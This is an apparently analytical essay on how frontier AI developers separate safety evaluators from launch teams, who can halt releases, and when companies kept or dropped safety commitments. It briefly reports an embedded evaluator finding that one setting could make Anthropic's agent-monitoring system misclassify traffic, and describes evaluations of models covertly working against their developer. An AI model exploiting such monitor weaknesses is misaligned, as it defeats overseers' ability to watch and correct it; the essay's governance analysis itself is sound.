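OpenAI has published more about who reviews test results than about who employs the testers. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as a "cross-functional body", so some members may also be responsible for products. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. However, OpenAI says company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the board learns about the tests at least partly from the managers it is supposed to supervise.

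Schuett describes Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team as having an explicit mandate to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. This kind of separation is useful because the team succeeds by finding problems, but it works on alignment rather than dangerous capabilities.

Schuett mentions that Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which is mostly concerned with the company's ethical principles. He also notes that a separate team might run "assurance evaluations" before a release, using prompts that the development team cannot see, and cites a 2024 paper led by Laura Weidinger, a Google DeepMind researcher. Hiding the prompts also prevents developers from training the model to pass those tests.

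None of these descriptions covers who sets the evaluators' pay, who can reassign them, or which gets priority when a test and a launch need the same chips.

The safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and OpenAI's only "when available and feasible", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A company on a tight schedule could easily decide that outside testing doesn't meet these conditions.

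### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes a version for AI companies.

| Line | Who would fill it | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology or scientific officer | Build models and manage the risks |
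| Second | Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process | Advise the builders, monitor them and challenge their decisions |
| Third | Internal auditors, who report to the board | Check the work of everyone else and tell the board what is wrong |

Schuett's proposal divides testing among more than one group. The builders have to look for risks themselves, and the auditors could bring in a red team to find risks everyone else had missed. He advises against simply giving the risk managers' job to an existing technical safety or ethics team, because such teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

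The model only partly protects against deadline pressure. Risk managers belong to management, so a chief executive in a hurry has authority over both them and the builders. Critics of the model in banking say that risk staff are too close to the people making the profits and come to share their attitudes. Risk staff may also not realize that they see only what the builders choose to show them. And when three groups are in charge, each can assume that another is checking.

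The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is a little more evidence for internal audit on its own. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the sample is small, and passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

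### What internal auditors could do

Internal audit has the most independent reporting line in a company because it answers to the board, not the executives. Schuett argues that auditors could examine how a developer chooses its capability evaluations, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework. An engineer who thought a manager was hiding a result could report it to them in confidence.

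When Schuett wrote in 2022, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have its own internal audit function. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, do have internal auditors, but Schuett says these teams often neglect the risks that AI poses to society.

Auditors can slow a launch. Schuett suspects that an audit would have found flaws even in OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4. Repeating the assessment might then have taken weeks or months more. He also warns that executives can find informal ways to influence auditors, and that companies eager to release may press them to rush.

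An audit doesn't have to finish before any particular launch. An auditor could compare the testing a developer planned for its last five releases with the testing it did, checking how many attempts the team dropped and whether anyone stopped elicitation while scores were still rising. This would be too late for those five models, but the board would know before the sixth whether its managers had been cutting tests short, and the launch team couldn't use a launch date to pressure the auditor.

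### Outside evaluators still depend on the developer

Outside testers' careers are separate from the launch, but their work still depends largely on the developer, which decides when they receive the model and which version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR's work on o3 used earlier checkpoints, so OpenAI's general statement doesn't show what each group tested.

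Some evaluators also depend on developers for income. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or model credits, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a tester who wants another contract still has a reason to be easy to work with. The pressure is probably weaker than on Boeing's delegated inspectors, who certified aircraft for the US regulator while on Boeing's payroll.

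OpenAI's right to approve what testers publish can also outlast the launch. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, including "versions and snapshots". Read literally, these terms would require a tester who found something alarming in an early checkpoint to get permission to publish it even after the launch, if OpenAI had released only a later version. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, but by then few people would be using the model.

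One way to reduce this dependence is to stop tying outside assessments to launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. The companies still approved which private information METR could disclose.

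### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded evaluator gets much closer to the developer. METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

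In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations.

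| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
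| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later assessment of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a deal in which OpenAI pays for computing power, equipment and office space. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

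If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release, so a complaint that testers need more time could reach people able to provide it.

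The conflict rules apply to individual evaluators. OpenAI approves each embedded member of Transluce's staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Its protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict where people may work after an assessment. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor, but the periods can also protect an evaluator's judgment. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, so they have less reason to please a future employer.

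Transluce keeps editorial control of its public report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other private information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, don't let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

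All four pilots concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring. None puts outsiders in charge of testing a finished model for dangerous capabilities in the weeks before release, when deadline pressure does the most harm. Transluce may come closest, because it will review the quality of OpenAI's own tests and could notice if they were rushed.

### The critics, and Anthropic's version

Several safety researchers said the program fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before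 any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the program as a whole, though he is glad OpenAI is running it at all and approves of its choice of partners. He considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work than to independent assessment.

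The restrictions on talking to employees are probably the most serious for anyone worried about deadlines. Test logs can show that a team made 50 attempts at a task, but not that it had planned 200 or that a manager told it to stop early. The engineer who knows this may not be on the approved list, or may not want to say it with OpenAI listening. An embedded evaluator could solve part of the problem by asking for the original test plan, which is another reason to set plans in advance.

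Anthropic promised broader access in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to treating a team of outside evaluators much like employees, with ongoing access. They would verify that Anthropic follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could check whether Anthropic had given its testers the time it promised them. None of OpenAI's pilots appears designed to provide a similar check.

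So far, Anthropic does not appear to have published terms as detailed as Transluce's, so it is hard to tell whose evaluators will have more freedom. Charnock and colleagues suggest that good terms would include continuous access, a reason whenever the developer refuses a request, and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such programs may achieve little if the findings have little influence on actual decisions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. That could happen if a company advertised its embedded evaluators while excluding them from its launch decisions.

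### What separation costs

A separate team usually knows the model less well than the people who trained it. They already know which tools the model handles badly and which prompts produce its best results, while the separate team has to discover this.

Some tests are also impractical for outsiders. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained them further to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few other organizations have the infrastructure for this, so OpenAI ran the tests itself and asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. Their feedback changed the final procedure. This arrangement uses insiders' knowledge and lets outsiders object, but the reviewers have to trust that OpenAI ran the tests as described.

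Separation can also delay warnings. A researcher who watches a model every day may notice a new ability weeks before a separate team receives a checkpoint. Once the separate team finds a problem, it may have little influence over the training that would fix it. A developer should therefore keep some evaluators close to training and have a different group run the tests that decide whether a model is released.

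Embedding evaluators takes time for both the developer and the evaluation organization. The developer has to vet the evaluators, supply equipment and answer their questions. Few evaluation organizations are qualified, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some may have to move staff away from pre-release testing, which could make that testing more rushed.

Whether separation is worth these costs depends partly on how much time the testers get. Return to the earlier illustration, in which a hidden capability takes 60 days to find on average. Suppose that a shared team, once it has found the evidence, reports it clearly 70% of the time and explains it away otherwise, while a separate team reports it 95% of the time. These percentages are invented. The chance that reviewers hear about the capability is then:

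| Who tests | 7-day test | 28-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team | 7.7% | 26% |
| Separate team that knows the model equally well | 10.5% | 35% |
| Separate team that loses two days learning about the model | 7.6% | 33% |

Those two lost days cancel out the whole benefit of separation in a one-week test but hardly matter in a four-week test. A developer that moves its evaluators to a new department but keeps a one-week schedule may gain nothing.

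### Which kinds of separation help with a deadline?

| Kind of separation | Effect on bias | Effect on a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Strong, because launch managers can't lean on the testers | Helps only if the testers' manager can delay the launch |
| Pay and promotion | Strong | None directly, though testers can ask for more time at less risk to their careers |
| Budget | Some | Useful, because testers can prepare early and keep their staff through the final weeks |
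| Computing time | Little | Useful, because long attempts can run while the product also needs chips |
| Right to publish | Strong, because a bad result is harder to bury | Indirect, because a company may allow more time if the public will learn that testers had four days |

An evaluation team with a separate budget and reserved computing time can do more in the days it has, but it doesn't get more days. A developer that wants separation to protect evaluations from deadline pressure also needs a minimum testing period or someone who can delay the release.

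Reserved computing time is probably the easiest of the five for an outsider to check. The company's records should show who used its chips in the month before a launch, and an auditor could tell within an afternoon whether the evaluators got the time reserved for them.

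## Who can stop a release?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision to release a model, and only the board and its safety committee can overrule that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. The RSO can probably block a release by refusing to approve it, but Anthropic's policy is unclear on this. Neither company clearly gives any employee a veto that no executive can override.

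### Four ways to say no

Someone who thinks the testers need more time could have any of four powers. An adviser can recommend waiting, but somebody else decides. A required approver can hold up a release just by not signing. A veto holder can stop a release that everyone else has approved. Someone with a right of appeal can take a decision to the board.

A required approval can protect a test from a deadline better than a veto can. Suppose launch day arrives while a test is still running and the person responsible hasn't decided what to do. The release waits if it needs that person's approval, but goes ahead if they only have a veto. However, the chief executive may be able to replace someone who refuses to approve a release. An appeal to the board helps only if the release waits for the board's answer or the board answers quickly.

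METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the elements these policies tend to share. The two are connected, because a condition for halting has little effect unless someone has the authority to declare that a model has met it.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Under Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4, effective July 2026), staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. The RSO also approves "relevant" deployment decisions, oversees whether the safety work has enough resources, and interprets the policy.

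The policy has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the RSO. The most natural reading is that both must agree, so either can block a release. The RSO's authority to interpret the policy supports this reading, since an RSO who refused to sign could also rule that the signature was necessary. But a chief executive could reply that the RSO is an employee and that somebody has to break a tie.

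The RSO's ability to stop a release depends heavily on how secure the job is. The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to remove than an ordinary manager, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind its competitors.

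Anthropic's board usually hears about the decision afterwards. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a risk report, they must "promptly" share it and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2024 version of the policy required them to share both before going ahead.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Appointing directors gives the Trust a lot of influence over the company's direction, but it is a slow way to affect a particular launch.

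The board and the Trust have more direct power over a release when a major part of Anthropic's case for it is that rivals' models already pose similar risks, so one more adds little. Both bodies must then explicitly approve the risk report. A stricter rule is sensible here because the argument is most tempting just after a competitor's launch. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role.

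Risk reports leave a larger gap because they do not come out with each new model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis. The rule about board and Trust approval mentions only risk reports, so it is unclear whether it covers these analyses. For a launch between reports, the RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions may be the only firm check.

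Under changes made in April 2026, the Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). But an outside review is unlikely to stop a launch. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews completed before the board and the Trust review the report.

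Employees can also reach the board indirectly, by anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the policy to executives. At least one of the executives who receive these reports must not answer to the RSO, and if a complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, a board member must also receive it. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly if it substantiates a breach that involves a material safety risk. Other reports reach the board in quarterly updates, by which time the model may have been on sale for weeks. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay a release during an investigation.

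### OpenAI's advisers and its board

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone they designate) appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. Leadership could therefore replace a member who keeps recommending delays when their term ends, without having to fire them.

The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, but leadership decides whether to release the model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can do so without the SAG's participation, and the framework specifically rules out a "filibuster", in which the group would block a decision by drawing it out. There is a reasonable case for the rule when a released model turns out to be dangerous and waiting for a committee meeting would delay its withdrawal, but the rule applies equally to a decision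 to launch.

The framework also calls for the SAG's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This adds to the existing deadline pressure on the SAG, whose most useful recommendation may be to delay a launch.

The SAG has some authority of its own. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision, which can determine whether the model needs a full review. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group also settles disagreements over whether to make a safety incident public. The SAG can ask for deeper tests, but leadership can launch the model without waiting for them.

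The framework has a fast-track procedure for cases where a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The SAG processes the report urgently, and its chair works with leadership on any immediate response. The procedure is meant for emergencies, not for launches that are behind schedule. The framework does not set a time limit for fast-track or ordinary reviews.

The quality of the SAG's advice depends on the reports it receives. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. If those leaders mostly work separately, the SAG may be one of the few places where anyone looks at all the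 evidence on a model together.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above management and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the committee halt a release, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow. But the committee may lack the information it needs to use this power, because the framework does not require the chief executive to tell it before a launch that he has overruled the SAG.

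The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, oversees the risks covered by EU rules, according to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. That document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company decides on deployment. The subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU code, but the Frontier Governance Framework does not explicitly give its board the power to withhold a model from European customers.

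OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. A company could easily combine this public acknowledgment with Anthropic's rule, which involves two more bodies in the decision.

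These rules may change when OpenAI finishes revising the framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, and it does not appear to have published new rules on who decides.

### Other developers

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance program, or to their delegates. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, gives that decision to a leadership team that can approve the release, ask for more testing or require more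 safeguards.

xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks and sets numerical limits for some test results. A risk owner is responsible for reducing a risk, which is not the same as being able to stop a release. A numerical limit can stop one without anybody having to confront the chief executive, provided that nobody changes the limit.

All four companies' documents leave the decision inside the company, mostly with management. The table compares the bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose rules are more detailed.

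| Body | Who appoints and removes its members | Power over a release | Deadline for its decision | Who can override it | Does the company publish its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Policy does not specify | Approves relevant deployments; decides on risk reports with the chief executive | None | Unclear if the chief executive disagrees | Risk reports, with redactions; no rule for individual approvals |
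| Anthropic's board | The Trust can appoint a majority | Must approve risk reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | None | No executive | No rule |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Same approval as the board; can request outside review | None for the Trust; reviewers have 30 days | No executive, but a supermajority of stockholders can change its powers | No rule; an outside review it requests may be public or private |
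| OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's leadership appoints members for one year | Advises; decides which models the framework covers | None; urgent track for fast-moving risks | OpenAI's leadership | Employees can request a summary |
| OpenAI's leadership | The board appoints the chief executive | Makes the final decision | None | The board and its safety committee | Reasoning published for major releases |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Framework does not specify | Reviews decisions; can halt a release | None | No executive | No rule |

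None of these bodies has to decide by a set time, which helps if the release has to wait for their decision. But if a body only advises, the release can go ahead before its advice arrives.

### A release due on Friday

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Friday. By Wednesday the automated tests are complete, and every score is below its threshold. Experts need another ten days to finish a slower study of whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The head of testing wants to wait for the study, but the chief executive wants to launch.

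OpenAI's framework requires every model it covers to complete the full set of automated evaluations before deployment. The expert study is a deep dive, which the company has to run only if it decides that it needs more evidence. Since the automated scores are all low, the SAG may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend nothing further, or it may recommend finishing the study.

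If the SAG recommends waiting, the chief executive can still launch on Friday and accept the remaining risk. He can also keep the date more cautiously by treating the model as if it had reached the High level and releasing it with the safeguards for that level. OpenAI has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. If those safeguards already exist and work well, the missing result matters much less. They would not be enough if the experts suspected that the model had reached the Critical level.

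The head of testing can raise a concern about how the company is implementing the framework, but the launch does not have to wait for an answer. The safety committee could halt the launch if somebody told its members by Friday and they agreed to meet. They would then have about two days to understand a technical dispute that the company's specialists had not settled.

Anthropic's policy has no fixed list of tests, so an unfinished study does not by itself break a rule. If the model is much more capable than its predecessors, the company has to publish an analysis of its risks, but it could disclose there that the study is incomplete. On the natural reading of the policy, the model cannot launch without approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the RSO refuses, the chief executive can try to persuade the RSO, ask the board to step in, or look for a new RSO.

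Now suppose the chief executive points out that two competitors already sell models with similar abilities. A risk report that relied heavily on this argument would need approval from both the board and the Trust, which would be hard to get in two days. If the argument appeared in a separate analysis of one model, the chief executive could claim that the requirement doesn't apply, but the RSO, whose job is to interpret the policy, could disagree.

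OpenAI's chief executive can release a model if nobody else acts, whereas a release at Anthropic probably also needs the approval of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). This is a significant advantage of Anthropic's design, but it depends on an interpretation of the company's policy. Anthropic could confirm that interpretation in one sentence, for example by stating that a deployment needs the approval of both the chief executive and the RSO, and that the chief executive cannot dismiss the RSO without the consent of the board and the Trust.

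### Should anyone have a true veto?

The main reason to give someone a veto is independence, because a person with a veto doesn't have to guess what the chief executive will tolerate. An adviser has to persuade the chief executive, who set the launch date. After losing a few times, the adviser may start recommending only what the chief executive is likely to accept, and the company will then appear on paper to always follow its advisers.

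Anthropic accepts a version of this argument for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research. It recommends that developers restrict how even their most privileged employees can use such models, "up to and including the company's CEO". If a chief executive shouldn't be able to get around the rules for using a model, it is odd to trust the same person to judge whether testers have had enough time with it.

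The argument against giving a safety officer a veto is that the officer would get the blame for a disaster but bear little of the cost of a needless delay, and so might stop too many releases. A chief executive answers to the board for both the harm a model does and the money a delay costs. Delay can also be bad for safety if the new model fixes a flaw in the one already on sale. Needless delays become more likely as more people hold vetoes. If five people each wrongly stop 5% of safe releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop about 23% of safe releases.

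A safety officer's veto can also let a chief executive avoid responsibility. If a model later causes harm, the executive can point out that the officer could have stopped the release and didn't. When the officer only advises, it is clearer that the executive made the decision.

I find the accountability argument persuasive against giving one employee an unlimited veto, but much less persuasive against giving a board committee that power. The committee can be answerable for the company's success as well as its safety, and the chief executive doesn't choose its members' next jobs. But it is slower and knows less about the tests, so it can't be the only protection.

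### A veto that costs too much to use

A veto may also fail because nobody dares to use it. Stopping a launch means confronting the chief executive in front of the whole company, perhaps over a model that turns out to be harmless. An officer may feel able to do that once, and will save it for a case where they are nearly certain the model is dangerous. People are almost never that certain when a test is unfinished. Senior risk officers at banks face a similar problem.

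An example with invented costs shows why a smaller power can do more good. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, canceling a release costs 20, and holding it for a short time to finish a test costs 1. If the model is dangerous, the test reveals this 80% of the time, and the company then cancels. The test never raises a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of a hold is

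1 + *p* × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100) = 1 + 36*p*.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Hold and finish the test | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 60% | 60 | 22.6 | 20 |

An officer who can cancel a release but not hold it should allow it when the chance of danger is 10%, even though a hold would reduce the expected loss by more than half. With these numbers, a hold is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between about 2% and 53%. That range probably covers most cases where people seriously disagree about an unfinished test.

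A power to hold a release, separate from the power to veto it, lets an officer delay the release by claiming only that a test needs more time. An officer with only a veto could in principle stop the release for ten days and then lift the veto, but using it would look like a declaration that the model is unsafe.

OpenAI already has a rule like this for training. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous first.

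A similar rule for releases could let the RSO or the chair of the SAG hold a launch for up to 14 days to finish a named test. Any extension would need the board's approval. The chief executive could end a hold early, but only after giving written reasons to the board's safety committee at least two days before the launch. The company would publish those reasons with the system card. The chief executive would remain accountable for the decision, and the committee would learn of the dispute in time to use its veto.

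Officers might use holds too freely, so the company should allow only one per test and publish how many holds officers have used. It should also worry if a dozen launches pass without a hold, because either every important test finished on time or officers have stopped using their power to delay a release.

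## Have AI developers kept these safeguards when it cost them?

AI developers have sometimes kept these safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra because tests suggested a dangerous level of hacking ability, and in September it scrapped a newer model shortly before launch. But Microsoft has skipped a required safety approval, Google and xAI have released models weeks before publishing safety reports on them, and Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to pause before ever having to act on it.

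Few of these cases test the five safeguards directly. No leading developer appears to have promised a minimum testing period before release or registered a test plan, so there is no record of whether they would keep such commitments. Most of the evidence concerns related promises, such as getting approval, publishing test results and strengthening protections when a model crosses a capability threshold. It still gives some idea of how companies behave when a safety rule becomes burdensome to follow.

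### The approval Microsoft skipped

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose job was to review new models before release. That year Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into a version of its Bing search engine and tested it on users in India without asking the board first.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, its spokesman Frank Shaw confirmed that small tests had included results from the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) adds that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the missing approval from an employee, not from management.

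Microsoft was preparing a new Bing to compete with Google and launched it in February 2023. This was an obvious source of pressure, but nobody has shown that the board was skipped to meet a particular date.

Microsoft was able to release the model to users on its own, so the required approval could delay the launch only if Microsoft asked the board for it. According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing to stop the wider rollout once it learned of the tests. A company could make such an approval harder to skip by having its release software block the release to customers of any checkpoint that lacks a recorded signature.

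### Late tests and late reports

Anthropic disclosed lapses in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its safety framework. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had also run some evaluations without standard elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which might have raised the scores slightly. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because its models were well short of the thresholds, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests.

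The overrun is almost reassuring, since the team chose to finish late rather than cut the evaluations short. The missing techniques matter more because weak elicitation is a likely result of rushing, but Anthropic did not blame the weak elicitation on a deadline.

Google and xAI drew complaints about late safety reports. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, both had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include promises to be open about how they assess risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card with its first safety results 22 days later, on April 16. It said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its promise, and the company replied that it was meeting its commitments.

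xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published a model card on August 20, 42 days later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticized the gap in public. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results at the time.

Both companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI, though neither has said that this delayed its reports. A company that publishes a report late may have finished testing before the launch and been slow to write up the results, or it may still have been testing while customers used the model. Outsiders can't tell which unless the report gives the date of each test.

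Google's reply is also worrying because the public could already use the model, even though the company called the release "experimental". If that label is enough to postpone a safety report, product teams with a deadline will probably use it often.

### A rule with two readings

On February 5, 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released it without the protections against misaligned behavior that the company's own framework required at that level.

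OpenAI replied that the framework required those protections only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on long tasks without human help. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but the Midas Project also disputed that claim. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied with the law. No authority appears to have publicly ruled on the complaint.

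OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but it explained it in the system card for the model that benefited from it, on the day of the launch. Readers therefore have to guess how much the launch influenced the decision. OpenAI could have avoided this suspicion by clarifying the rule when no product depended on the answer.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its first safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

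Anthropic's main reason was its worry that pausing alone would let the least careful companies set the pace. GovAI describes another reason: crossing a capability threshold could trigger very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

Deadline pressure creates the same temptation. Dropping the pause reduces that temptation but also makes the score less useful, since a high score no longer requires a pause. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

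The commitment had always been weaker than many people believed. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The next version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures.

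GovAI at first criticized Anthropic for dropping the commitment. It argued that the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted more scrutiny than admitting a high risk in a published report. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. It later became more favorable, partly because it had never thought a pause likely and partly because it preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow. But it listed promises that Anthropic could still have made alone with fairly little sacrifice, such as requiring board approval for any model above a certain level of capability.

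Anthropic did not break its rule, and it kept its existing protections in place. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Changing a rule openly is better than quietly ignoring it, but the result is much the same for anyone who was relying on the pause, because Anthropic withdrew the promise when it began to expect that keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. A developer could withdraw a voluntary minimum testing period for the same reason.

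### Promises that depend on rivals

In place of the pause, version 3.0 has commitments tied to what competitors do. They concern models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic comes to believe that it has lost its lead.
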